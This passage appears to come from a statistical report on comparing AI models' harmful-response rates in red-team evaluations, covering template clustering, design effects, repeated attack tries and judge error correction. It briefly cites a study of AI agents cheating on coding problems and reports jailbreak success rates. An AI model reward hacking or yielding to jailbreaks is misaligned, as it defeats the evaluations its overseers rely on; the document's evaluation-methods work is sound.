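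Some of the variation came from changing the temperature. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, the labels changed between seeds on 13% to 24% of prompts. At zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, they still changed on 5% to 12%. One reason is that the computations aren't exactly repeatable. Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text in all five runs on only 17.6% of prompts, compared with 73.4% for Llama. The judge also varied, giving mixed labels to identical responses on 9 of the 154 prompts where Qwen's text never changed, so it caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 label changes at zero temperature. The argument for needing no test relies on a fully deterministic model, which is an idealization even at a temperature of zero.

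The changes were concentrated in certain kinds of request. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label on 89% of the 112 copyright prompts, but on none of the 15 self-harm prompts. An evaluator with a limited budget could therefore learn more by repeating borderline prompts than by repeating every prompt equally, as long as each prompt still has the same weight in the final average.

Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and ten or more for deployment decisions. These numbers come from measuring how well a few responses to a prompt reproduce the most common label among all 20 responses to it. They are useful when the prompt set is the target, but they don't show how many prompts an evaluator needs to represent a wider population. The study also covers only fairly small models and direct requests, so the rates may differ for the largest models and for jailbreaks.

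### Counting prompts or counting responses

Kaur discusses a result that shows why the unit of analysis matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that, on 4 of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is a rate of 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09% if the prompts are treated as independent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, so the 1.2% is a share of prompts, not of responses.

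Kaur points out that users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is more relevant to deployment, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate it. If one harmful response out of five was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22%. Counting 4 harmful responses out of 1,640 would give the lowest of these rates and an interval of about 0.07% to 0.62%, which is far too precise. The card reports that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, which shows that responses to the same prompt weren't independent. The prompt-level rate also has a problem, because it can rise with the number of attempts if any one of them can flag a prompt.

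The same question applies to Anthropic's test with 61 malicious coding prompts, each run ten times, where Mythos 5.1's refusal rate was 6.7 points higher than Opus 5's. If all 610 responses per model were independent, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the p-value below 0.001. If each model instead responded to a given prompt the same way all ten times, there would be only 61 independent results per model, the unpaired standard error would be 6.1 points, and the p-value would be 0.27.

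For the fixed set of 61 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.9 points if repeated runs were independent, so Opus 5 clearly failed more often on these prompts. It is much less certain that it would fail more often on other malicious coding requests. A paired analysis might reduce the 6.1 points, but it can't be done from the published rates.

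## Prompts that share a template, a source or an attack

Ten answers to one coding prompt aren't independent results, and ten prompts that differ only in wording aren't fully independent either. In the invented evaluation, the seven prompts on which only A fails come from three of the 12 templates. An evaluator has to decide whether to count them as seven pieces of evidence against A or something closer to three.

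Public red-team sets contain a lot of repetition. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts are near-identical to others at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts counted as unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal-sized sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had less duplication, at 16%. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said that the harmful requests in another collection, BeaverTails, were mostly rewordings of the same few actions.

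### Why the earlier methods miss this

All the earlier methods treat prompts as independent. An exact unconditional test multiplies one probability per response, which is correct only if, given the true failure rates, the result on one prompt doesn't help predict the result on another. The Mantel-Haenszel test assumes that a category's failures are equally likely to fall on any of its responses. McNemar's exact test treats each discordant prompt as a separate coin toss. G-computation's robust variance accounts for dependence only if the evaluator specifies which responses belong together.

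Stratifying by harm category doesn't help much, because it removes differences between categories but not differences among the four templates within each category. In category 1, all four A-only failures come from the same template.

### The design effect

Suppose a set has G templates with m paraphrases each, so n = Gm prompts. One model's result on a prompt, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, has variance V = p(1 − p). Results on two prompts from the same template have correlation ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, and results from different templates are unrelated. The total for one template then includes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

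variance of a template's total = mV + m(m − 1)ρV = mV × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding up the G templates and dividing by n² gives

variance of the failure rate = (V/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for survey sampling in 1965. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. Confidence intervals widen by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a design effect of 1.5 makes them about 22.5% wider.

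Even a weak correlation between prompts from the same template matters when many prompts share it. Kaur calculates that with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for templates of 10 prompts and 3.4 for templates of 25. If the analysis ignored the templates, a test at the nominal 5% level would have a false-alarm rate of roughly 15% with templates of 10 and 29% with templates of 25.

When templates differ in size, people often put the average size into the formula, which can make the correction much too small. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checked its 200 harm queries for near-duplicates and counted 162 effectively unique ones. It concludes that intervals treating all 200 as independent are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. But the duplicates are concentrated in a few groups, the largest with 12, 9 and 7 queries. If queries in the same group always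 had the same outcome, the correct factor would be 1.56, because large groups add more to the variance. A factor of 1.11 would be correct if the correlation within groups were about 0.16. Comparing the wording of prompts can show which ones belong together, but not how similar their outcomes are.

### The correlation that counts when comparing two models

The same derivation works for a paired comparison. Let D again be A's result on a prompt minus B's. Replacing the single model's results with these differences gives

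variance of d = (variance of D / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ_D]

where ρ_D is the correlation between the values of D on two prompts from the same template. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines the equivalent quantity for repeated coding tasks as the share of the variance in paired differences that lies between tasks.

This correlation can be much lower than either model's own. For two prompts i and j from one template,

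Cov(D_i, D_j) = Cov(A_i, A_j) + Cov(B_i, B_j) − Cov(A_i, B_j) − Cov(B_i, A_j)

If a template is equally hard for both models, all four covariances are the same and the result is zero, because the failures it adds to both totals cancel out of the difference. If a template exposes a weakness that only A has, the last two terms are zero and nothing cancels.

For example, suppose both models fail on 20% of 60 prompts, five from each of 12 templates, and each model's results have a within-template correlation of 0.5. The design effect for either model alone is 3. The next table shows the effect on the difference between their failure rates, assuming the two models' results are no more alike on the same prompt than on two paraphrases of it.

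| Template effects that the models share | ρ_D | Design effect | Paired standard error, ignoring templates (points) | Correct standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Half | 0.33 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| None | 0.50 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 12.6 |

Some sources warn that clustering shrinks the sample, while others say that shared prompts act as blocks and make a comparison more precise. Both are right, but about different parts of a template's effect. The part common to both models disappears when we subtract one model's rate from the other's, and the part specific to one model inflates the variance of the difference. Multiplying the unpaired formula's variance by the single-model design effect would give 12.6 points in every row, more than twice the correct figure in the first row.

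*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) is a real case where the distinction matters. Four models answered 120 prompts five times each, and Żatuchin recorded whether each response named an individual professional, such as an estate agent. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258. With 20 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. This correction suits the overall naming rate and comparisons between professions, since each prompt concerns only one profession. It would be wrong for comparing two of the models, because both answered every prompt.

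The same prompt set can therefore have different effective sample sizes in different analyses. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 rows of data were worth about 217 independent observations at the median and about 621 at the 95th percentile.

*DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fallacious arguments on request, includes both kinds of template. On a template that directly asked for a personal attack, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a fallacy 4.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 100% of the time. On five other templates, both models produced one at least 96% of the time, and their rates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The published rates imply a ρ_D of about 0.9 across these six templates. For comparing these two models, the six templates would be equivalent to only about seven independent prompts, however many topics an evaluator inserted into them.

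### The invented evaluation by template

To account for templates, we add up D within each one and treat the 12 totals as the data. Writing T for a template's total and T̄ for the average total, the clustered sandwich variance is

variance of d = Σ (T − T̄)² / n²

The totals are 4, 2, 1 and nine zeros. The two prompts that draw harmful responses from both models add zero, whichever templates they come from. The variance is (16 + 4 + 1 − 49/12)/3,600, or 0.0047, and the standard error is 6.9 points, compared with 4.1 when each prompt counts separately. The design effect is 2.7, which corresponds to a ρ_D of about 0.43. The 60 prompts are therefore equivalent to about 22 independent ones.

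With a standard error of 6.9 points, z is 1.70 and p is 0.09, so A's failure rate is no longer significantly higher than B's. A common small-sample correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), here 12/11, which raises the standard error to 7.2 points. Using a t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom instead of the normal then gives p = 0.13 and a 95% interval from −4.1 to 27.4 points.

The stratified and regression methods give nearly the same answer once they treat templates as clusters. G-computation's clustered standard error is 6.9 points whatever regression the evaluator fits, because the predictions cancel as they did for single prompts. Stratifying by harm category lowers the standard error only to 6.6 points.

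Whether to treat templates as clusters depends on what the evaluator wants to generalize to. If the evaluator cares only about these 12 templates, perhaps because they are known jailbreaks, the templates should be treated as strata, and differences between them add no uncertainty.

| What a new evaluation would redraw | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| New paraphrases of the same 12 templates | 3.1 |
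| 60 separately written prompts | 4.1 |
| 12 new templates with five paraphrases each | 6.9 |

McNemar's p-value of 0.016 is still evidence that the models differ on at least some of these 60 prompts, provided responses vary independently from prompt to prompt. It doesn't show that A would fail more often on prompts from other templates, though most readers would interpret it that way.

Writing more paraphrases of the same templates barely improves the comparison. If ρ_D stayed at 0.43, 50 paraphrases of each template would increase the set to 600 prompts but raise the effective sample size only from 22 to 27, and adding more could not raise it above 28. With 120 templates of five prompts each, a set of 600 would have an effective sample size of about 219.

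### Tests with few templates

The clustered variance is reliable when there are many clusters, however many prompts each contains. Here one template, with four A-only failures, accounts for 69% of the sum in the variance formula. Leaving it out would reduce the estimated difference from 11.7 to 5.5 points. *SameFact* (2026), a safety evaluation with 43 families of templates, reports how its results change when each family is left out in turn. It also recalculates its intervals by resampling whole families, and again with 51 narrower groups. Other small evaluations could do the same with little extra work.

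The t distribution and the G/(G − 1) factor are easy to apply, but may correct too little. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026) notes that simulation studies typically recommend a correction when there are fewer than 30 clusters. With 22 clusters, it used the wild cluster bootstrap, which raised a p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018. In *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), an economics paper, the same bootstrap raised a p-value that was already based on a t distribution from 0.042 to 0.057.

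The wild cluster bootstrap first fits the data as if the null hypothesis were true. It then draws a random sign for each cluster, multiplies all the cluster's residuals by it, and recalculates the test statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic tends to be when there is no difference. When two models answer the same prompts and there are no covariates, this is the same as randomly swapping the labels A and B on whole templates.

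With so few templates, we can list every possible swap. Only three templates have a nonzero total, so there are eight combinations of signs. Two of them, all positive and all negative, give a difference as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. The smallest possible p-value follows the same rule as in McNemar's exact test, with templates in place of discordant prompts. To reach the 5% level, the test needs at least six templates with nonzero totals, all with the same sign. More failures by A on paraphrases of the same three templates therefore cannot make the result significant.

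This sign-flip test is exact if, under the null hypothesis, a template's total is as likely to be −4 as +4. That is true if the two models are interchangeable, but it may not be if they only have equal average failure rates, for example when A fails often on a few templates and B fails once on many. The wild bootstrap can also fail. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of how generative AI affects learning, got p-values of about 1.0 from it in two analyses because the residuals within clusters varied too little, and rightly treated these p-values as uninformative.

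A different bootstrap resamples whole clusters, but it can be unreliable when failures are rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 20 items with 84 responses each. For one effect on harmful responses, the ordinary p-value was 0.025 and the bootstrap p-value was 0.18. The estimate kept its sign in 99.5% of resamples, but some resamples contained so few harmful responses that their standard errors became unstable. The paper kept 0.025 as its main result. However, the ordinary p-value is also unreliable with 20 clusters and rare outcomes, so calling the effect unresolved would be safer.

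There is also a version of McNemar's test for clustered pairs, which Valerie Durkalski and colleagues published in 2003. When all templates are the same size, its statistic is

z = ΣT / √(ΣT²)

For the invented data, this is 7/√21, or 1.53, and p is 0.13. With one prompt per template, the formula reduces to McNemar's z. The formula is easy to calculate by hand, but it relies on a normal approximation that is hard to justify with only three nonzero totals.

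| Method | Unit of evidence | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired Wald | Prompt | 0.005 |
| McNemar, exact | Prompt | 0.016 |
| Clustered sandwich, normal curve | Template | 0.09 |
| Clustered sandwich, small-sample factor and t | Template | 0.13 |
| McNemar for clustered pairs | Template | 0.13 |
| Sign flips of whole templates | Template | 0.25 |

For a set this small, the sign-flip test is the best choice for a p-value because it doesn't need a variance estimate, and the t interval is reasonable to report alongside it. With 30 or more templates, the corrected sandwich variance should usually be enough.

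These paired methods don't apply if the models answered prompts from different templates. Medicine has the same problem when each patient receives one treatment in both eyes. Shen, Ma and Tian developed stratified tests for such paired organs in *Common risk difference test and interval estimation of risk difference*. In their simulations, a score test had high power and kept its error rate near the intended level. Their method assumes that the correlation within each pair is the same in both treatment groups, which is hard to defend for two models with different safety training.

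### Modelling the dependence

An evaluator can build the dependence into a statistical model instead of correcting a variance afterwards. For one AI model's failure rate, the beta-binomial distribution does this by giving each template its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread determines ρ.

The beta-binomial model is most useful when an AI model never fails. If the 60 prompts were independent, an AI model with a true failure rate of 5% would have a 4.6% chance of passing them all. With 12 templates of five prompts and ρ = 0.4, that chance rises to 20% under the beta-binomial model, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 60 passes rises from 4.9% to 9.2%. Putting the effective sample size of 23 into the ordinary binomial formula would give an upper bound of 12.2%. Kaur warns against this shortcut because the exact binomial interval requires a whole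 number of independent trials. She recommends a beta-binomial interval or generalized estimating equations, a regression method that allows for clusters.

A run with no failures contains no information about ρ, so the evaluator has to assume a value. Fitting a separate beta-binomial to each AI model's results would also lose the benefit of testing both models on the same prompts.

Mixed models handle shared prompts by giving each template and each prompt a random effect, a deviation drawn from a distribution whose variance the software estimates. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, proposes

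score = overall average + AI model's effect + template effect + prompt effect + error

This equation has templates where the original has clusters of questions. It extends easily to more than two AI models. But it gives both AI models the same template effect, so that effect cancels from the difference between them. On the invented data, the standard error would be about 4.2 points, the same as if the templates didn't exist. Mandujano Reyes presents Miller's clustered formula for two models as a special case of this equation, but Miller's formula also covers templates that affect only one of the models. To cover those templates, the equation needs another random effect for each combination of AI model and template.

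With 12 templates and 11 failures, that extra variance may be hard to estimate. Mandujano Reyes found that fitting a mixed model to weakly clustered yes/no data can return a variance of zero, so the results no longer account for the clustering, and no obvious error appears. A logistic mixed model also gives odds ratios for a given template, so the evaluator has to average its predictions to get a risk difference.

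*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) studied AI agents that could cheat on coding problems. Its main analysis was a logistic mixed model with random effects for problems. It guarded against relying on one method by repeating the comparison with a Mantel-Haenszel test, which ignores the clustering by problem, and with generalized estimating equations, which allow for it.

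Hierarchical Bayesian models add prior distributions for the unknown quantities. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends them for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. These models pull each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has little data, which makes extreme results from a handful of prompts less misleading.

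Their equation for comparing two AI models has the opposite problem to Mandujano Reyes's. It gives each model its own effects for every domain and subdomain, so it has no term for a group of questions being hard for both models. A red-team comparison needs both shared and model-specific template effects, and either framework could include them.

In their examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts 95% of its weight on subdomains varying by less than about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. Red-team templates can vary far more. For example, A fails on at least four of five paraphrases of one template and never on most of the others. With so little data, such a tight prior could make the interval too narrow, so an evaluator should choose a wider prior and check how much the answer changes. Fitting the model also means running thousands of simulation steps and checking that they have converged.

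One of their decision rules is risky for small sets. They call two AI models equivalent if one's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model tested on few prompts has a wide interval that could easily contain the other model's, so too little data could be mistaken for evidence of equal safety.

### How strong the dependence is in practice

Kotawala measured the correlation that matters for comparisons, using MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala compared each of the ten highest-ranked models with the next in rank, which gave nine pairs, and called a pair unresolved if the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Four pairs were unresolved when questions were treated as independent, and six were unresolved when questions were clustered by subject.

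The correlations were tiny, with a median of 0.001 and a maximum of 0.036, but each subject has about 859 questions. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the design effect was 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621. Their 6.6-point gap came mostly from a few subjects.

The result depends on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved. Random groups brought the number back to four, as expected. The difficulty groups are a poor guide because Kotawala formed them from the same models' results. The count of six is also too pessimistic if MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects are the ones a reader cares about, because the subjects are then strata. Harm categories are usually strata too, because evaluators choose them deliberately, whereas templates are usually a few of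 the many that someone could have written.

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 5,180 questions from 118 rules for maintaining industrial equipment, about 44 per rule. A paired test of the top two models gave p = 0.15 when the unit of analysis was the question and p = 0.51 when it was the rule. They report an intra-cluster correlation of 0.896, but this can't be right for individual questions, because it would mean that models nearly always got all or none of a rule's questions right, and that happened in only 7.3% of cases. Their rule-level intervals are 3.2 times as wide as the question-level ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. For the difference between the top two models, the published figures imply only about 0.1, so roughly half of the correlation seems to cancel when the models are compared.

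The next table compares the estimates. It includes *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which tested research ideas in 200 groups of six comparisons and found that clustering by group widened intervals by 11% to 27%.

| Source | Cluster | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotawala | Subject | Difference between two models | 0.001 (median) |
| *What Proves You Wrong* | Shared context | One model's rating | 0.05 to 0.12 (implied) |
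| De Silva and colleagues | Rule | Difference between two models | 0.1 (implied) |
| De Silva and colleagues | Rule | One model's accuracy | 0.2 (implied) |
| *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* | Coding problem | Cheating by an agent | 0.26 |
| *DeflectBench* | Template, six of 15 | Difference between two models | 0.9 (implied) |

Narrower clusters tend to have higher correlations. The poor coverage that Qiu found with 10 mathematics templates would correspond to a correlation of about 0.8.

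There appear to be no published estimates of ρ_D for two models on templated harmful prompts. The DeflectBench figure comes close, but it is based on six templates and concerns rhetorical fallacies. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a mixed model to jailbreak attempts and found that differences between prompts accounted for about half of the variance on the log-odds scale. Its prompt effects are common to all the models tested, so they cancel when two models are compared. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) is a closer guide to the variation that remains. Across five models and four safety benchmarks, the interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance, so which model looked safer depended heavily on the benchmark. The benchmarks measured different kinds of safety, however, so this reflects subject matter as well as source.

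Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models, and none reported the dependence between prompts, although developers could estimate it from results they already have. Until they report it, readers can check how much dependence would make a result lose significance. The paired Wald result on the invented data stays significant as long as ρ_D is below about 0.27. The observed value is 0.43, and several of the correlations in the table are close to 0.27 or above it.

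Prompts can also belong to two kinds of cluster at once. If an evaluator combines 20 harmful requests with 10 jailbreak wordings, each of the 200 prompts shares its request with 9 others and its wording with 19 others. To allow for both, the evaluator can add the variance clustered by request to the variance clustered by wording, then subtract the variance that treats prompts as independent. This is reliable only with enough requests and enough wordings, and 10 wordings are few.

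### Attack campaigns

Dependence is strongest in adaptive red-teaming, where an entire campaign counts as one trial. Kaur says that counting a campaign's prompts separately is the most likely way to misuse the calculations in the evaluator's favour. A second trial is independent only if it uses a different attacker or random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

Suppose each model faces ten attackers, who each run a campaign of 100 prompts, and they break A in eight campaigns and B in three. Each campaign counts as one result, so the evaluator has only ten results per model from 1,000 prompts. If different attackers worked on each model, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.07. The evaluator can't pair individual prompts across models, because each campaign adapts to the model it targets.

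If the same ten people attack both models, their campaigns can be paired. McNemar's test then applies to attackers instead of prompts, and differences in their skill cancel out. Attackers may learn from their first campaign, so half should start with A and half with B, as in a crossover trial. The gain from pairing may be modest, since in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* the variance on the log-odds scale was 0.43 between participants and 3.67 between prompts.

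Automated attacks raise the same issue, though it is harder to see. CAISI's jailbreak comparison used only the wording that worked best on each model, so all 30 of a model's results depend on one jailbreak. Those results show how consistently that jailbreak works across requests, but they form a single cluster, so they can't show how much the comparison would change with a different jailbreak. To learn which model resists jailbreaks better in general, an evaluator needs results from many jailbreaks, with each one counted as a cluster.

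## Whether the failure counts mean the same for both models

The calculations so far assume that every recorded failure is real and that a failure by A means the same thing as a failure by B. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound before anyone runs a statistical test, because the two rates estimate different quantities or have different measurement errors. A better variance formula can't fix either problem, since it accounts only for chance variation.

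### Comparable quantities and valid measurements

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the estimated quantities to be comparable. An attack success rate estimates a probability that depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker pursues, and the attack conditions, such as the number of attempts allowed. If these differ between A and B, the rates aren't comparable. Testing more prompts wouldn't fix this, just as enrolling more patients wouldn't make three-year survival on one treatment comparable with two-year survival on another.

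The second condition, measurement validity, is that the observed rates measure those quantities accurately. This can fail if the prompts aren't harmful. One published set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked its ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. On a set like this, a model that is more willing to answer harmless questions gets a higher failure rate.

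### Counting a prompt as failed if any try fails

Evaluators often send each prompt k times and count it as failed if any response is harmful. If a single try fails with probability p, and tries are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A prompt with a 1% chance of failure per try will fail at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack generated 392 responses per prompt and used the most promising one, while the second got a single response.

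To see how much the extra tries mattered, they ran 100 harmful prompts under 49 settings for how the model chooses its words, with 49 responses per prompt at each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to succeed on any one try, but they gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and small chances add up over 49 tries. They also sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

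The number of tries can also change which model has the higher failure rate, if a prompt counts as a failure when any try fails. Suppose A always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, while B has a 5% chance of failing each time it is given any prompt. With one try per prompt, A's failure rate is 10% and B's is 5%. With three tries, A's is still 10% but B's is 14%, and with ten tries B's is 40%. Both the one-try and ten-try comparisons are correct, but the ten-try rates apply to a persistent attacker rather than someone who asks once. An evaluator should use the same number of tries for both models and report that number, preferably along with the failure rate per try.

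### How judge errors change the observed rates

Let π be a model's true failure rate. The judge flags a share TPR of the harmful responses (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). The expected observed rate combines the two:

observed rate = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × π

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the first FPR cancels when we subtract B's rate from A's:

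observed difference = (TPR − FPR) × (π_A − π_B)

Equal error rates therefore shrink the difference by a constant factor. Suppose the true rates were 15% and 3.3%, as observed in the invented evaluation, and the judge had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The expected observed rates would be 17.8% and 7.8%, shrinking the difference from 11.7 to 9.9 points. With 60 prompts per model, these observed rates would give an ordinary Wald p-value of 0.10 instead of 0.024.

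Two equally safe models would have equal observed rates on average, so this kind of error reduces power without causing extra false alarms. But it makes a non-inferiority test too lenient, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) points out for a similar test in drug discovery. With the judge above, a true increase of 5.5 points would look like 4.7 points, within a 5-point margin.

False positives matter most when failures are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same pattern in content moderation. If the two models' true failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of only 2% would flag 2.9% and 2.4% of their responses. Most of the flagged responses would be harmless, and the ratio of the failure rates would appear to be 1.2 instead of 2.

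Unequal error can create a difference between equally safe models. If both have the true rate π,

observed difference = π × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − π) × (FPR_A − FPR_B)

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, both true rates are 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second. Equal judge accuracy on both models therefore doesn't show that their failure counts are comparable. At the lower failure rates typical of red-teaming, almost all of the difference in FPR is added to the difference in observed rates. If both true rates were 3% and the judge had the same TPR for both models but an FPR 6 points higher for A, A's observed rate would be 5.8 points higher than B's.

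A small p-value doesn't rule out labeling errors as the cause of a difference, because it only shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. In the 46% and 60% example, the ordinary Wald test would find a significant difference about 52% of the time with 100 prompts per model, and almost always with 1,000. Exact tests have the same weakness because their guarantee applies to the judge's labels, whether or not those labels are right.

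On a small set, a few judging errors can change the result. In the invented evaluation, A fails seven prompts that B passes. If A's responses to two of them were actually harmless, the exact McNemar p-value would rise from 0.016 to 0.06. Few automated judges could achieve an error rate as low as two in 120 responses.

### How judges of harmful responses go wrong

Judges often make different errors on different models because the models write differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, an error that was rare on other models. In the same study, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge put the attack success rates at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put them at 64% and 36%.

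*SARSteer* (2025), which studies models that take audio input, compared an AI judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 harmless responses (14%) and missed 3 of the 186 harmful ones. In all 43 false positives, the model had refused and then added harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger. *SARSteer* therefore treats its judged attack success rates as upper bounds. That is reasonable for one model, but when two models are compared, one that explains its refusals could look worse than an equally safe one that refuses in a single sentence.

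*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on responses from four open-weight models, using 6,642 human labels. When harmful and harmless responses were equally common, HarmBench's judge was right about only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests, compared with 58% of Gemma 27B's. These figures make judges look worse than they would in an ordinary evaluation, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easily judged plain refusals. Still, the gap shows that a judge's accuracy can differ between models, so their failure counts may not be comparable.

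The paper also shows that judge errors accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge independently flags 2% of harmless responses, a model that never fails will appear to fail on 64% of prompts after 50 tries each. One attack tested generates many slightly altered versions of each prompt. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after correction for the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

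Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent judges would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 300 pairs of responses from a safety data set. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.60. By the design-effect formula that also applies to prompts from one template, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones on tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

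Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models check answers to reasoning questions ten times each. On their main question set, the ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. An evaluator can use a panel's majority verdict as the label for a response, but shouldn't count each vote as a separate observation. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' resampled comparisons, counting votes separately gave a significant difference that disappeared when each pair of responses counted once.

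### Correcting the rates with hand labels

If people label some of the responses, the evaluator can estimate TPR and FPR and solve the equation for the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and give its variance. Written for a failure rate, with r for the observed rate and π for the corrected one, it is

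variance = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

where n is the number of judged responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the hand-labelled set. The last two terms in the numerator are the cost of having to estimate the judge's error rates. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² makes all three terms larger, especially when the judge is poor.

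The next table applies the correction to the invented evaluation, treating prompts as independent and using the paired standard error. Each hand-labelled set has 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, and the judge's TPR is always 90%.

| Hand-labelled sets | FPR for A | FPR for B | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11.7 | 4.1 | 0.005 |
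| One, used for both models | 2% | 2% | 13.3 | 4.8 | 0.005 |
| One per model | 2% | 2% | 13.3 | 5.6 | 0.018 |
| One per model | 8% | 2% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.31 |

Sharing one set simplifies the comparison because FPR cancels from the difference, but it assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models. The last row shows that, without this assumption, the evidence against A largely disappears if the judge wrongly flags four of A's 50 harmless responses and one of B's.

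Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example in which AI judges assessed two models' reasoning on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower on Mistral Large's raw verdicts. Correcting both models' scores with hand labels for Qwen alone widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). Using separate labels for each model brought the estimated difference close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

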